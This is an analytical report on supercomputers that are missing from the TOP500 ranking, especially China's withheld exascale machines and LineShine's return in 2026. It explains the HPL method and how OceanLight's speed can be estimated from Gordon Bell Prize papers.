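# Supercomputers missing from the TOP500 and what they mean for counting national compute

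## What the TOP500 measures and which machines it misses

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose operators choose to enter them. A supercomputer here means many processors joined by a network fast enough for them to work together on one problem. The ranking began in June 1993 as "an exercise for a small conference in Germany" (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), and its compilers have updated it every June and November since. Over three decades it became the usual source for comparing countries' computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that earlier statistical studies of supercomputers had relied on it exclusively because no other large dataset existed.

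The TOP500 is a very incomplete count of the machines countries own. It omits government machines used for secret work, most of the biggest machines China has built in the past several years, and nearly all of the large clusters of AI chips that companies own. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, shows how large a single omission can be. It entered the June 2026 list at No. 1 as "a previously unlisted system" (TOP500, 2026).

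### How a machine gets onto the list

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. An operator runs a standard test program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), and submits the result through the TOP500 website. In 2026 the deadlines for new systems were June 5 and October 24. The form asks for the manufacturer, the site, the year of installation, the field of use, the number of processors and the memory.

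TOP500 checks its entries only lightly. For a random sample, it asks whoever supplied the information to put it in direct contact with the site. It also reserves the right to verify any result independently and to remove any entry without giving a reason. Even so, TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* says that errors are "bound to exist".

To be listed, a system must be general-purpose, meaning it can solve a range of scientific problems. It must also stay in service for an extended period, which rules out hardware assembled temporarily to win a place. Computer makers may list only a limited amount of equipment at their own sites. These rules don't exclude AI hardware as such. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine that runs on Nvidia H100 chips, ranks seventh.

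### One HPL run, worked through

HPL solves a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. It fills a square table, *n* rows by *n* columns, with random numbers and then eliminates the unknowns one at a time, much as a school pupil solves two equations in two unknowns. At step *k* the program subtracts multiples of one row from every row below it. That changes a block of about (*n* − *k*) by (*n* − *k*) numbers, and each number costs one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up the steps gives

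$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 2(n-k)^2 \approx \tfrac{2}{3}n^3 .$$

Working back through the table to get the answers takes only some multiple of *n*² more operations, which is negligible when *n* is in the millions.

The score is this operation count divided by the running time. Because the count is fixed in advance, TOP500 also has to fix the method. Strassen's algorithm, for example, multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the textbook method. The rules forbid it because the score would include operations the machine never performed. They also require full 64-bit arithmetic throughout and forbid programs that find a rough answer in a shorter number format and then refine it.

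LineShine's TOP500 entry gives *n* as 37,647,359, and the run took 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. So

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 37{,}647{,}359^{3}}{16{,}181\ \text{s}} \approx \frac{3.557\times 10^{22}}{16{,}181\ \text{s}} \approx 2.198\times 10^{18}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

An exaflop/s is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflop/s is a thousandth of that. LineShine's result works out to 2.198 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, exactly the figure on the list. The published size, time and speed are therefore consistent, but this doesn't prove that the run took place. For that, readers depend on TOP500's contact with the site.

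The entry also shows that LineShine has at least 11.3 petabytes of memory, because a table with 37.6 million rows and columns holds about 1.4 × 10^15 numbers at eight bytes each. Operators have good reason to fill the memory. The arithmetic grows with the cube of *n* and the data only with its square, so processors spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network on a bigger problem. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests a problem that takes up about 80% of memory.

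The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the highest speed it reached on HPL, which for LineShine is 2.198 exaflop/s. Rpeak is the speed its hardware could reach in theory, calculated by multiplying the operations each processor can complete per clock cycle by the clock rate and the number of processors. TOP500 calls this "a paper computation", a speed that no program will exceed. LineShine's Rpeak is 2.736 exaflop/s, so it reached 80% of its peak, while the American machines El Capitan and Aurora reached 64% and 51% of theirs. El Capitan would still rank first by Rpeak, at 2.821 exaflop/s.

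This distinction matters for unlisted machines because an outsider who knows the number and type of a machine's chips can calculate Rpeak but has to guess Rmax. Among the five fastest listed machines, Rmax ranges from 51% to 82% of Rpeak, so the guess can be far off even when the chip count is right, and estimates that confuse the two speeds are even less accurate.

### Why 64-bit speed is a poor guide to AI training

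Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three, and FP8 uses eight bits and keeps roughly one. A simulation of the climate or of an explosion takes so many steps that small rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the answer, so scientists mostly use FP64. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers in roughly the right direction, which works with much less precise arithmetic. Shorter numbers also need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip of the same size can do far more operations on them per second.

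For a long time the choice of number format had little effect on the ranking, because a machine that was fast in one format was fast in the others. According to Pilz and colleagues, this changed with the arrival of tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices in short formats. The speed of chips with tensor cores rose quickly at 16 and 8 bits but slowly at 64 bits.

Japan's Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, uses general-purpose processors and no AI chips. Eagle is only 27% faster than Fugaku on HPL, but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

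| | Eagle (Microsoft, US) | Fugaku (RIKEN, Japan) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL result, 64-bit (Rmax) | 0.561 exaflop/s | 0.442 exaflop/s | 1.3 |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit (Rpeak) | 0.847 exaflop/s | 0.537 exaflop/s | 1.6 |
| Theoretical peak, 16-bit | about 14.2 exaflop/s | about 2.1 exaflop/s | 6.6 |
| Theoretical peak, 8-bit | about 29 exaflop/s | about 4.3 exaflop/s | 6.7 |
| H100-equivalents | 14,400 | about 2,200 | 6.6 |

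The 8-bit figures come from Pilz and colleagues. The 16-bit figures follow from Eagle's 14,400 H100 chips and from the design of Fugaku's processor, which doubles its speed each time the numbers halve in length. Going from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers makes Fugaku eight times as fast and Eagle about 34 times as fast.

These are peak speeds, but a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, suggests that machines can also reach them in a real program. It solves the same kind of equations as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in short formats and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy, a shortcut that HPL forbids. In the June 2026 results, a SoftBank machine with Nvidia B200 chips, CHIE-4, reached 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP against Fugaku's 2.0, although Fugaku's HPL score is more than three times as high. LineShine ranks first on HPL but came fourth on HPL-MxP, so the fastest computer on the list is not the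 fastest for AI work. Its HPL-MxP score was only 3.6 times its HPL score, which TOP500 attributes to a design without dedicated low-precision accelerators.

Counting capacity for AI requires a different unit, usually the H100-equivalent. A machine's size in H100-equivalents is its peak speed at 16 bits divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which is about 989 teraflop/s (989 × 10^12 operations per second). The H100 figure excludes sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip zeros and doubles its advertised speed.

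The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it leaves out memory and the network between chips, and it undervalues chips whose main advantage is at 8 bits or fewer. It is also based on theoretical speed, so, like Rpeak, it overstates real performance. But outsiders can calculate it from a chip count, which is often the only figure they can find. No fixed rate converts HPL scores into H100-equivalents. Each exaflop/s of HPL performance corresponds to about 26,000 H100-equivalents on Eagle and about 4,900 on Fugaku. Estimating a country's AI capacity from its TOP500 total therefore requires knowing which kind of machine makes up that total.

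### The list in November 2026

The 68th list came out on November 16, 2026. Its 500 machines have a combined Rmax of 19.57 exaflop/s, all of it in 64-bit arithmetic, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report whose title calls the list the most boring in the project's history. The top ten had not changed since June. Five machines stand at or above one exaflop/s:

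| Rank | Machine | Country | Rmax (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | China | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | United States | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | United States | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | United States | 1.012 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 |

Together the five supply 38% of the total. The performance of the 500th-place machine rose from 2.662 petaflop/s in June to 2.857. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, which puts China seventh by number of machines.

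Only 27 systems on the list were new, the fewest in its history, and the list's combined speed rose by 4.4% in six months. The world's computing capacity is almost certainly growing faster. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Eagle, the highest-ranking cloud machine on the list, is equivalent to about a thousandth of that installed total. 翁 also reports that the TOP500's organisers say growth has moved to "AI factories", the industry's name for data centres full of AI chips.

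The June list, by contrast, made recent construction look larger than it was. Its total rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s, and LineShine accounts for 59% of the increase. LineShine's entry gives 2025 as the year of installation, so most of the increase came from one operator's decision to submit a result for a machine that already existed.

### Why machines are missing

The best-known absentees are Chinese. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 and has 18 now, because its operators stopped submitting new machines and the rising entry threshold pushed old ones off. They probably stopped partly to avoid American sanctions. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, they did not withdraw the machines already listed. One machine that had scored 2.7 petaflop/s kept its place in June 2026 and lost it in November, though the machine itself had not changed. The falling count therefore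 reveals almost nothing about how many new supercomputers China has built.

A second group of machines is missing because governments use them for intelligence or weapons work and keep their existence or size secret. Some machines used for secret work are still listed, such as El Capitan, which belongs to the US nuclear weapons programme and ranks second.

Companies mostly don't submit their machines because a listing does little for them. A submission ties up the whole machine and the engineers who tune it. LineShine's final run alone, at the 42.2 megawatts its entry reports, would have used about 190 megawatt-hours. A company with paying customers also loses the revenue it could have earned in those hours. Pilz and colleagues add that firms prefer to hide the number and size of their clusters from rivals.

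The last reason is a principled objection to the benchmark. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, never submitted Blue Waters to the TOP500. The machine had a theoretical peak of 13.3 petaflop/s, and NCSA ran it for American scientists until the end of 2021. NCSA had designed it to sustain a petaflop/s on real scientific programs and held that HPL measures the wrong thing. A buyer who optimises a machine for HPL may spend money on arithmetic circuits that such programs leave idle.

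Results from HPCG, another benchmark on the TOP500 site, support NCSA's point. HPCG imitates scientific programs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory. LineShine manages 22 petaflop/s on it, 1% of its HPL speed, and Fugaku, ninth on HPL, comes third. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* grants that the HPL result does not reflect overall performance, "as no single number ever can", but argues that any other test would be just as specific and that none is so easily available for every system. That is a fair defence of a ranking, but it does not help someone who wants a census, because the choice of benchmark kept a large machine off the list. Five years after that machine retired, half its peak speed would still exceed the list's entry threshold.

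The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes both NCSA and the Chinese national laboratories as boycotters, and notes that such centres may still run HPL when they test a new system. If an operator has run HPL privately, an Rmax exists and may later appear in a research paper, a talk or a late submission, as happened with LineShine. But most private AI clusters have no HPL result, so outsiders have to estimate their size from chip counts, spending or power.

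An owner with one machine on the list may have others that are not on it. Microsoft had six Azure systems on the June 2026 list, which shows that the company takes part but not how much it owns. Likewise, LineShine's entry does not mean that China's other machines are listed. When the November list appeared, TOP500 noted that "no other big system from China was reported".

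## China's submissions to the TOP500, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2022 China had more machines on the TOP500 than any other country. In November 2024 the organisers wrote in *El Capitan Achieves Top Spot Frontier and Aurora Follow Behind* that China "is not participating to the extent that it once did".

The table covers 14 of the 16 lists from June 2019 to November 2026. Most of the counts come from TOP500's announcements. TechPowerUp (2023) reprinted the November 2023 announcement, and the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives the country counts for that month.

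| List | Chinese systems | Share of the list's total Rmax | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 219 | 29.9% | TOP500 |
| November 2019 | 228 | 32.3% | TOP500 |
| November 2020 | 212 | about 23% | TOP500 |
| June 2021 | 186 | about 16% | TOP500 |
| November 2021 | 173 | – | TOP500 |
| June 2022 | 173 | – | TOP500 |
| November 2022 | 162 | – | TOP500 |
| June 2023 | 134 | – | TOP500 |
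| November 2023 | 104 | – | TechPowerUp |
| June 2024 | 80 | – | TOP500 |
| November 2024 | 63 | – | TOP500 |
| June 2025 | 46 | about 2% | TOP500 |
| June 2026 | 30 | at least 12% | Institute of Physics Belgrade |
| November 2026 | 18 | at least 11% | Xinhua |

Some counts differ by one between sources; the November 2019 press release, for example, gives 227 machines and 31.9% of performance. The shares for November 2020 and June 2021 are China's combined speeds (564.0 and 445.3 petaflop/s) divided by each list's total. The 2% for June 2025 comes from Wikipedia's article on the TOP500. The 2026 shares are minimums, calculated using LineShine's measured speed and, for every other Chinese machine, the lowest speed that qualifies for the list.

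Between June 2025 and June 2026, the number of Chinese machines on the list fell by a third, while China's share of the list's total performance rose about sixfold. LineShine accounts for nearly all of that rise. It is four times as fast as the 228 Chinese machines on the November 2019 list combined. No other Chinese machine ranks in the top 20 of the June 2026 list, compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

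### How machines drop off the list

A machine stays on the TOP500 until 500 listed machines are faster, or until its owner retires it and TOP500 finds out. Once submissions stopped, China's count was bound to fall quickly, because most of its machines were only just fast enough to qualify. In November 2019, China's listed machines had a combined speed of about 533 petaflop/s, of which two, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, accounted for 154. The other 226 averaged 1.7 petaflop/s, when the minimum for the list was 1.14. The minimum is now 2.86, so a typical Chinese machine from 2019 has dropped off the list, even if it is still running.

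The November 2026 list has 27 new machines, so 27 older ones must have dropped off. China's total fell from 30 to 18 even though it added at least one machine, so it lost at least 13. China had 6% of the machines on the June list but about half of those that dropped off, as would be expected if nearly all its remaining entries were old machines near the bottom.

Systems used to drop off the list faster. The last-place system in November 2019 had ranked 399th six months earlier, so about a hundred systems below it had dropped off. The last-place system in June 2026 had ranked 476th on the previous list, so about 24 had dropped off.

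In the table, China's count fell by 26 and its combined speed by 119 petaflop/s between November 2020 and June 2021. That fall in speed is too large to come only from slow machines dropping off the bottom of the list. Any newcomers are faster than the machines they displace, so even at today's threshold, a net loss of 26 machines in this way could remove only about 74 petaflop/s. Either some larger Chinese machines left as well, or one of TOP500's two totals is wrong.

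Some Chinese machines may have left the list because they were retired. In 2019, TOP500 removed Shoubu system B, a Japanese machine, after learning that its owner had shut it down, according to a TOP500 correction (2019). A general withdrawal by China is unlikely, because its two biggest entries were still listed in November 2024, with TaihuLight ranked 15th and Tianhe-2A 24th, according to Data Center Dynamics.

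### When the submissions stopped

Writers date the halt in China's submissions to 2017, 2019, 2021, 2022 or 2023. Most of the disagreement disappears if we consider the state's largest machines separately from the far more numerous commercial ones.

The Chinese state's largest listed machines before LineShine were TaihuLight (2016), from the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology, and Tianhe-2A, from the National University of Defense Technology. Data Center Dynamics dates the upgraded Tianhe-2A to 2017. The two machines ranked third and fourth in 2019, and no Chinese machine of similar size joined the list for the next six years. insideHPC's statement that China stopped taking part in 2017 is roughly correct for these two flagships but not for China's other machines.

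Commercial entries continued for years. Computer makers submitted many of them on behalf of internet companies, partly as advertising. In June 2019 the three biggest Chinese makers, Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon, had 307 systems on the list, more than the total of 219 located in China. HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019) recommended looking only at the top 100 to filter out these "Web-scale machines". The United States had the most systems in the top 100, although China had almost twice as many as the United States on the full list.

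New commercial machines from China were still appearing on the list in June 2021. ServeTheHome (2021) found Lenovo systems at sites listed only as "Service Provider T" and "Service Provider K", with ordinary Ethernet networks and no accelerators. By June 2023, new Chinese entries had almost stopped. TechSpot's *TOP500 supercomputer list* counted one new Chinese system that year, and TOP500 reported none in June 2024, November 2024 or June 2025. The best date for the end of all submissions is therefore 2023, the date given in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026).

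The remaining dates refer to other events. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts China's last HPL submission in 2019. The Lenovo systems of 2021 contradict this, though China's count did peak in 2019. A Chinese scientist's account of the halt reached the press in 2022.

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. China's last flagship submission was earlier, but the gap began to matter in 2021. Observers believe that China's first exascale machine, capable of an exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, started up that year. China's own ranking also includes a machine from 2021 that reached 125 petaflop/s, enough for third place on the TOP500 at the time. China may have had no new flagship to withhold before then, so nobody outside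 China can say exactly when it decided to stop submitting them.

The peak of 228 was inflated. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) describes how Lenovo divided an unnamed American software company's cluster into parts and submitted 19 of them as separate systems, out of 44 new entries on the June 2023 list. It adds that such practices had distorted the figures for makers and countries for years. China probably had fewer real supercomputers in 2019 than the list showed, and it now has many more than the list shows.

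### Why the flagships stayed off the list

Most explanations start with American sanctions. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. In June 2019 it added five Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the computer maker Sugon. In April 2021 it added seven more, including the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi, where TaihuLight stands, and Shenzhen, the future home of LineShine.

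The most direct testimony comes from an unnamed scientist involved in China's supercomputing work, who told the South China Morning Post that the supply of data to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). China's science ministry, which oversees supercomputing research, did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

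Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has given a similar account. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention rather than to hide any weakness. Chik's 2022 article *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* quotes him as saying that research papers proved the missing machines existed but that "nothing has been officially submitted".

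A published TOP500 entry names the machine's maker, processors and network, and American officials could use those names to decide which supplier to blacklist next. The South China Morning Post noted in 2022 that China was publishing less about its exascale prototypes than the TOP500 requires.

The evidence for this widely accepted explanation is thin. It consists of one anonymous source and Dongarra's reports of private conversations, and the people behind both may know one another. When China's count dropped sharply in June 2021, TOP500's organisers wrote in *Fugaku Holds Top Spot Exascale Remains Elusive* that there was little "definitive proof" of the reason. insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021) reported only rumours that China was holding back. But the anonymous source and Dongarra both describe a ban rather than a loss of interest, and a ban would explain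 why several rival institutions all kept their new flagships off the list.

Sanctions explain the commercial decline less well. China's count rose on the first list after the June 2019 additions. It later fell from 134 machines in June 2023 to 62 in November 2024, which DIGITIMES links to the blacklisting of Inspur in March 2023. But almost no new Chinese machines were entering the list by then, and attrition alone could have produced the rest of the fall.

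Interest in the list was also falling worldwide. ServeTheHome found that new machines made up more than a quarter of each list in 2018, but less than a tenth of the June 2023 list. It argued that buyers of Nvidia's best chips had stopped caring about the ranking. Chinese internet companies and their suppliers may have lost interest too.

### China's own Top 100 list

Chinese operators kept running HPL. A committee of the China Computer Federation and other Chinese bodies have published a ranking of the country's 100 fastest machines every year since 2002. According to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, the ranked machines had a combined speed of 1.398 exaflop/s in 2023 and 1.406 exaflop/s in 2024.

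Four of the top five machines in 2024 were anonymous, and none of those four was on the TOP500:

| Rank in China, 2024 | Operator as listed | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Year installed | On the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Server provider" | 487.94 | 620 | 2023 | No |
| 2 | "Server provider" | 208.26 | 390 | 2022 | No |
| 3 | "Server provider" | 125.04 | 240 | 2021 | No |
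| 4 | TaihuLight's developer | 93.02 | 125.44 | 2016 | Yes |
| 5 | "Server provider" | 87.04 | 160 | 2021 | No |

The four add up to 908 petaflop/s, about 65% of the Chinese list's total. They also confirm that China kept building supercomputers during the halt. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* reports that 21 of the 50 fastest machines on the 2023 edition dated from 2021 to 2023.

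The 2024 edition added very little. Tom's Hardware and Data Center Dynamics found no new machines on it, while insideHPC found two small ones, with peak speeds of 7.9 and 3.2 petaflop/s. The total rose by about 8 petaflop/s, so insideHPC is probably right.

Neither edition included an exascale machine, although Western specialists had long believed that China operated at least two, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. The Chinese list therefore also lacked the country's fastest machines in those years. Its compilers published the speeds of machines up to 488 petaflop/s but withheld the operators' names and the exact hardware, possibly to protect suppliers from sanctions.

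China's 2026 TOP100 list of high-performance computers came out on November 15, 2026, the day before the latest TOP500. *2026中国高性能计算机TOP100榜单发布* (赵, 2026) reports that LineShine leads the list, followed by two unnamed machines at 1.322 and 1.195 exaflop/s. These two would rank fourth and fifth on the TOP500, ahead of Aurora. 袁良 (Yuan Liang) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who presented the list, said that the three machines marked China's entry into the exascale era.

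LineShine accounts for 36% of the new list's performance, which implies a total of about 6.1 exaflop/s, more than four times the 2024 figure. Machines with undisclosed developers account for 57.76% of the total, or about 3.5 exaflop/s. Three of them, the two unnamed exascale machines and the 488-petaflop/s machine that led in 2024 and 2025, supply 3.0 exaflop/s, more than all of China's machines on the TOP500 combined, including LineShine.

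These are measured HPL results, so they are better evidence than an estimate from a chip count, but outsiders can't check them because the machines are anonymous and nobody abroad knows whom to ask. For its own entries, TOP500 can at least ask to speak to the site. 赵 says only that a server supplier installed the two exascale systems in computing centres, so either of them could be OceanLight or Tianhe-3, or both could be new. The jump in the total may therefore come as much from disclosing old machines as from building new ones.

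### The return in June 2026

Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, had expected China to have a machine as fast as LineShine, but its appearance on the June 2026 list surprised him. "What I'm surprised by is that they submitted it and want recognition for it," he told Reuters.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that China "is hoping to convince the world export controls are useless". He thought this message was misleading, because LineShine contains no advanced AI chips and would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their machines. His objection concerns what LineShine proves about AI, so it doesn't conflict with Snell's view that China wanted credit for designing its own processors.

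Chinese statements also stress self-reliance, but as an achievement rather than an argument about sanctions policy. Shenzhen Government Online (2026) and Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) both celebrated the first machine to pass two exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and showed its chief designer, Lu Yutong, collecting the award in Hamburg. In November she told 赵 (2026), in *“灵晟”超算蝉联全球超算双第一*, that Chinese supercomputing must keep up with the world's frontier while developing its own technical system and leading in key areas.

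The state-run Global Times came closer to Goodrich's reading. In *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, Ma (2026) quoted a Chinese telecoms analyst who credited years of investment "despite longstanding external restrictions". None of these statements explains why China submitted LineShine after leaving out its earlier flagships.

Tom's Hardware gives two practical reasons for disclosing LineShine. The machine reportedly had no public funding, which would make disclosure less politically sensitive. It also uses only Chinese parts, so the United States has no foreign component to cut off. The lack of public funding is unconfirmed and would be surprising for a machine at a national supercomputing centre.

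The second reason can't be enough on its own, because Dongarra has described several of the unlisted exascale machines as using Chinese-designed hardware too. China has returned to the list but still withholds the details that would be most useful to American officials. LineShine's entry names the processor, the LX2, but not the company that designed it or the factory that made it.

No other flagship followed LineShine onto the list in November 2026, which suggests that Beijing had not lifted a general ban. The two anonymous exascale machines had HPL results by November 15, but these may have come too late for the TOP500's October 24 deadline. The deadline doesn't explain the absence of the older 488-petaflop/s machine, whose result had been public in China for years and would have placed it eighth. LineShine so far looks like an exception that someone allowed, perhaps because it could take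 first place.

The one notable Chinese newcomer in November was CTyun HPC, a commercial system that belongs to the cloud business of China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. According to ServerNews, it combines processors from Hygon, whose chips had last entered the ranking in November 2018, with accelerators from the Chinese firm MetaX. 赵 gives its speed as 18.36 petaflop/s, which places it tenth in China but below the 22.74 petaflop/s needed for the top 100 of the TOP500. Like LineShine, it is a showcase for Chinese chips, and its owner and suppliers are named, unlike those of the large anonymous systems on the Top 100 list.

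## Estimating OceanLight and Tianhe-3 from research papers and expert accounts

Western specialists who refer to China's unlisted exascale supercomputers usually mean OceanLight and Tianhe-3. OceanLight, also called the new Sunway, succeeded TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3 succeeded Tianhe-2A. Their operators never submitted them to the TOP500, probably because of American sanctions. But scientists publish results from both machines, and papers about very large simulations usually describe the computer that ran them. Outsiders have estimated the speed of both machines from these papers and from the accounts of a few people with contacts in Chinese supercomputing.

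### What users publish

The most useful papers are entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, which the Association for Computing Machinery awards each year at SC, the main American supercomputing conference. According to The Next Platform, the prize goes to teams that can use as many of a supercomputer's cores (the parts of a processor that carry out instructions) as possible for real scientific work. Competing teams therefore have good reason to run on the whole machine and report its size.

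Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) won the prize with *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*. They used OceanLight to simulate the kind of random quantum circuit on which Google had claimed an advantage for its Sycamore quantum processor. The paper's opening table lists 107,520 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) and 41,932,800 cores for the run. This is exactly 390 cores per node, which matches the paper's description of OceanLight's processor, the SW26010P. The measured speed was 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

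Three of the six nominations for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize were for work run on OceanLight, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers' exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge*. The Next Platform argued in November 2021 that such papers served as a soft announcement, bringing China recognition for the machine without a full set of specifications or a benchmark score.

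### From a node count to an HPL speed

A prize entry reports the speed of one scientific program, so outsiders have to work out the HPL speed for themselves. They begin with the theoretical peak:

$$\text{Rpeak} = \text{nodes} \times \text{chips per node} \times \text{operations per chip per cycle} \times \text{clock rate}$$

They then multiply by an efficiency, the share of peak speed that related machines reached on HPL:

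$$\text{Rmax} \approx \text{Rpeak} \times \text{efficiency}$$

TaihuLight, whose specifications are public, shows how this works. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 40,960 nodes with one chip each. A chip has 256 compute cores that each complete 8 operations per cycle and four management cores that each complete 16. All run at 1.45 GHz, or 1.45 billion cycles per second. That gives a theoretical peak of 3.06 teraflop/s per chip and 125.4 petaflop/s for the machine. TaihuLight reached 93 petaflop/s on HPL, an efficiency of 74%.

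The same steps for OceanLight are:

1. Liu and colleagues used 107,520 nodes, with one chip in each.
2. Each chip has 384 compute cores. Their vector units are 512 bits wide, so they handle eight 64-bit numbers at once. One multiplication and one addition on each number make 16 operations per cycle, or 6,144 for the whole chip.
3. The compute cores run at 2.25 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor*. Each chip therefore peaks at 13.8 teraflop/s.
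4. Multiplying by the number of chips gives an Rpeak of 1.49 exaflop/s.
5. At TaihuLight's efficiency of 74%, Rmax would be 1.10 exaflop/s.

Some sources put the chip's peak at 14.03 teraflop/s instead of 13.8, probably because they include its six management cores. If these cores complete 16 operations per cycle, as TaihuLight's do, they add 0.2 teraflop/s at their clock rate of 2.1 GHz, which accounts for the difference. Including them raises OceanLight's peak to 1.51 exaflop/s.

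The efficiency is the least certain input, because TaihuLight is an older machine with a different chip. A closer match to OceanLight is the anonymous machine that led the 2023 edition of China's own Top 100 list. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 15,974,400 cores, which is exactly TaihuLight's 40,960 chips times the 390 cores on each OceanLight chip, so it is very likely a Sunway machine. The core count also makes it unlikely that the machine ran on recent American chips, which was Tom's Hardware's guess. The machine reached 78.7% of its peak on HPL, and at that efficiency OceanLight would reach 1.19 exaflop/s.

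The anonymous machine's peak works out to 15.1 teraflop/s per chip, 8% above OceanLight's, so it may use a faster version of the chip. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025), which relied on machine translation, lists the machine with 160,000 processors, a number incompatible with 390 cores per chip.

### Where such estimates go wrong

Many runs use only part of a machine. The Tom's Hardware article *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* attributed a run on 49,230 nodes to a new, larger supercomputer. Those nodes have a combined peak of only 0.69 exaflop/s, so they were probably a little under half of OceanLight. *Scaling Graph Traversal to 281 Trillion Edges with 40 Million Cores*, a paper on searching very large networks, reports a run on 103,912 chips.

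The largest run is therefore the best guide to a machine's size, though it sets only a minimum. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) reports a run on 108,960 nodes, which raises the peak to 1.53 exaflop/s and the estimated Rmax to between 1.13 and 1.20 exaflop/s. The reference page *New Sunway* lists three other counts: 107,520, 107,250 and 107,136. The 107,250 figure looks like a typing error, since its source article also gives 107,520. All four counts are within 2% of one another, so the choice barely affects the result.

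Differences in numerical precision cause larger errors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned OceanLight's reported HPL result of 1.05 exaflop/s, in 64-bit arithmetic, because the machine reached only 1.2 exaflop/s in a 32-bit simulation. But most scientific programs are much harder than HPL to run close to peak speed. The simulation reached about 40% of peak if OceanLight's chip is twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64, or about 80% if it is equally fast at both. Sources disagree about the chip's 32-bit speed, but neither percentage would make the HPL figure implausible.

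The opposite mistake produced estimates that were far too high. *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark with Linear Scalability* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reported 5 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that does most of its arithmetic in short formats. Before the paper was presented, The Next Platform halved that figure to get a 64-bit peak of 2.5 exaflop/s, and speculated that the full machine might reach 3. But OceanLight's chip is four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. OceanLight with 107,520 nodes has a 16-bit peak of 5.9 exaflop/s, so the benchmark result doesn't require a bigger machine.

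Application speeds can't substitute for HPL results either. The Next Platform reports that a jet engine simulation on about 58,000 of OceanLight's nodes sustained 115.8 petaflop/s, roughly 14% of those nodes' peak.

Clock rates often stay secret for years. In March 2022, The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* inferred OceanLight's clock rate from its chip's published speed. At TaihuLight's clock rate, a chip with 50% more cores than TaihuLight's and vector units twice as wide would reach 9.2 teraflop/s. The new chip reached 14.03, which implied a clock rate of 2.22 GHz. Later disclosures gave 2.25 and 2.1 GHz for the two types of core, so the inference was good, but it was not independent evidence of peak speed because it was calculated from the published speed.

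In February 2021, before the papers came out, The Next Platform guessed that OceanLight had twice as many cores per chip as TaihuLight, vector units twice as wide, the same clock rate and twice as many cabinets. Those assumptions give 1.0 exaflop/s, a third less than the papers later implied. The vector width was right, but the machine has fewer cores per chip than assumed, a much faster clock and 105 cabinets rather than 80.

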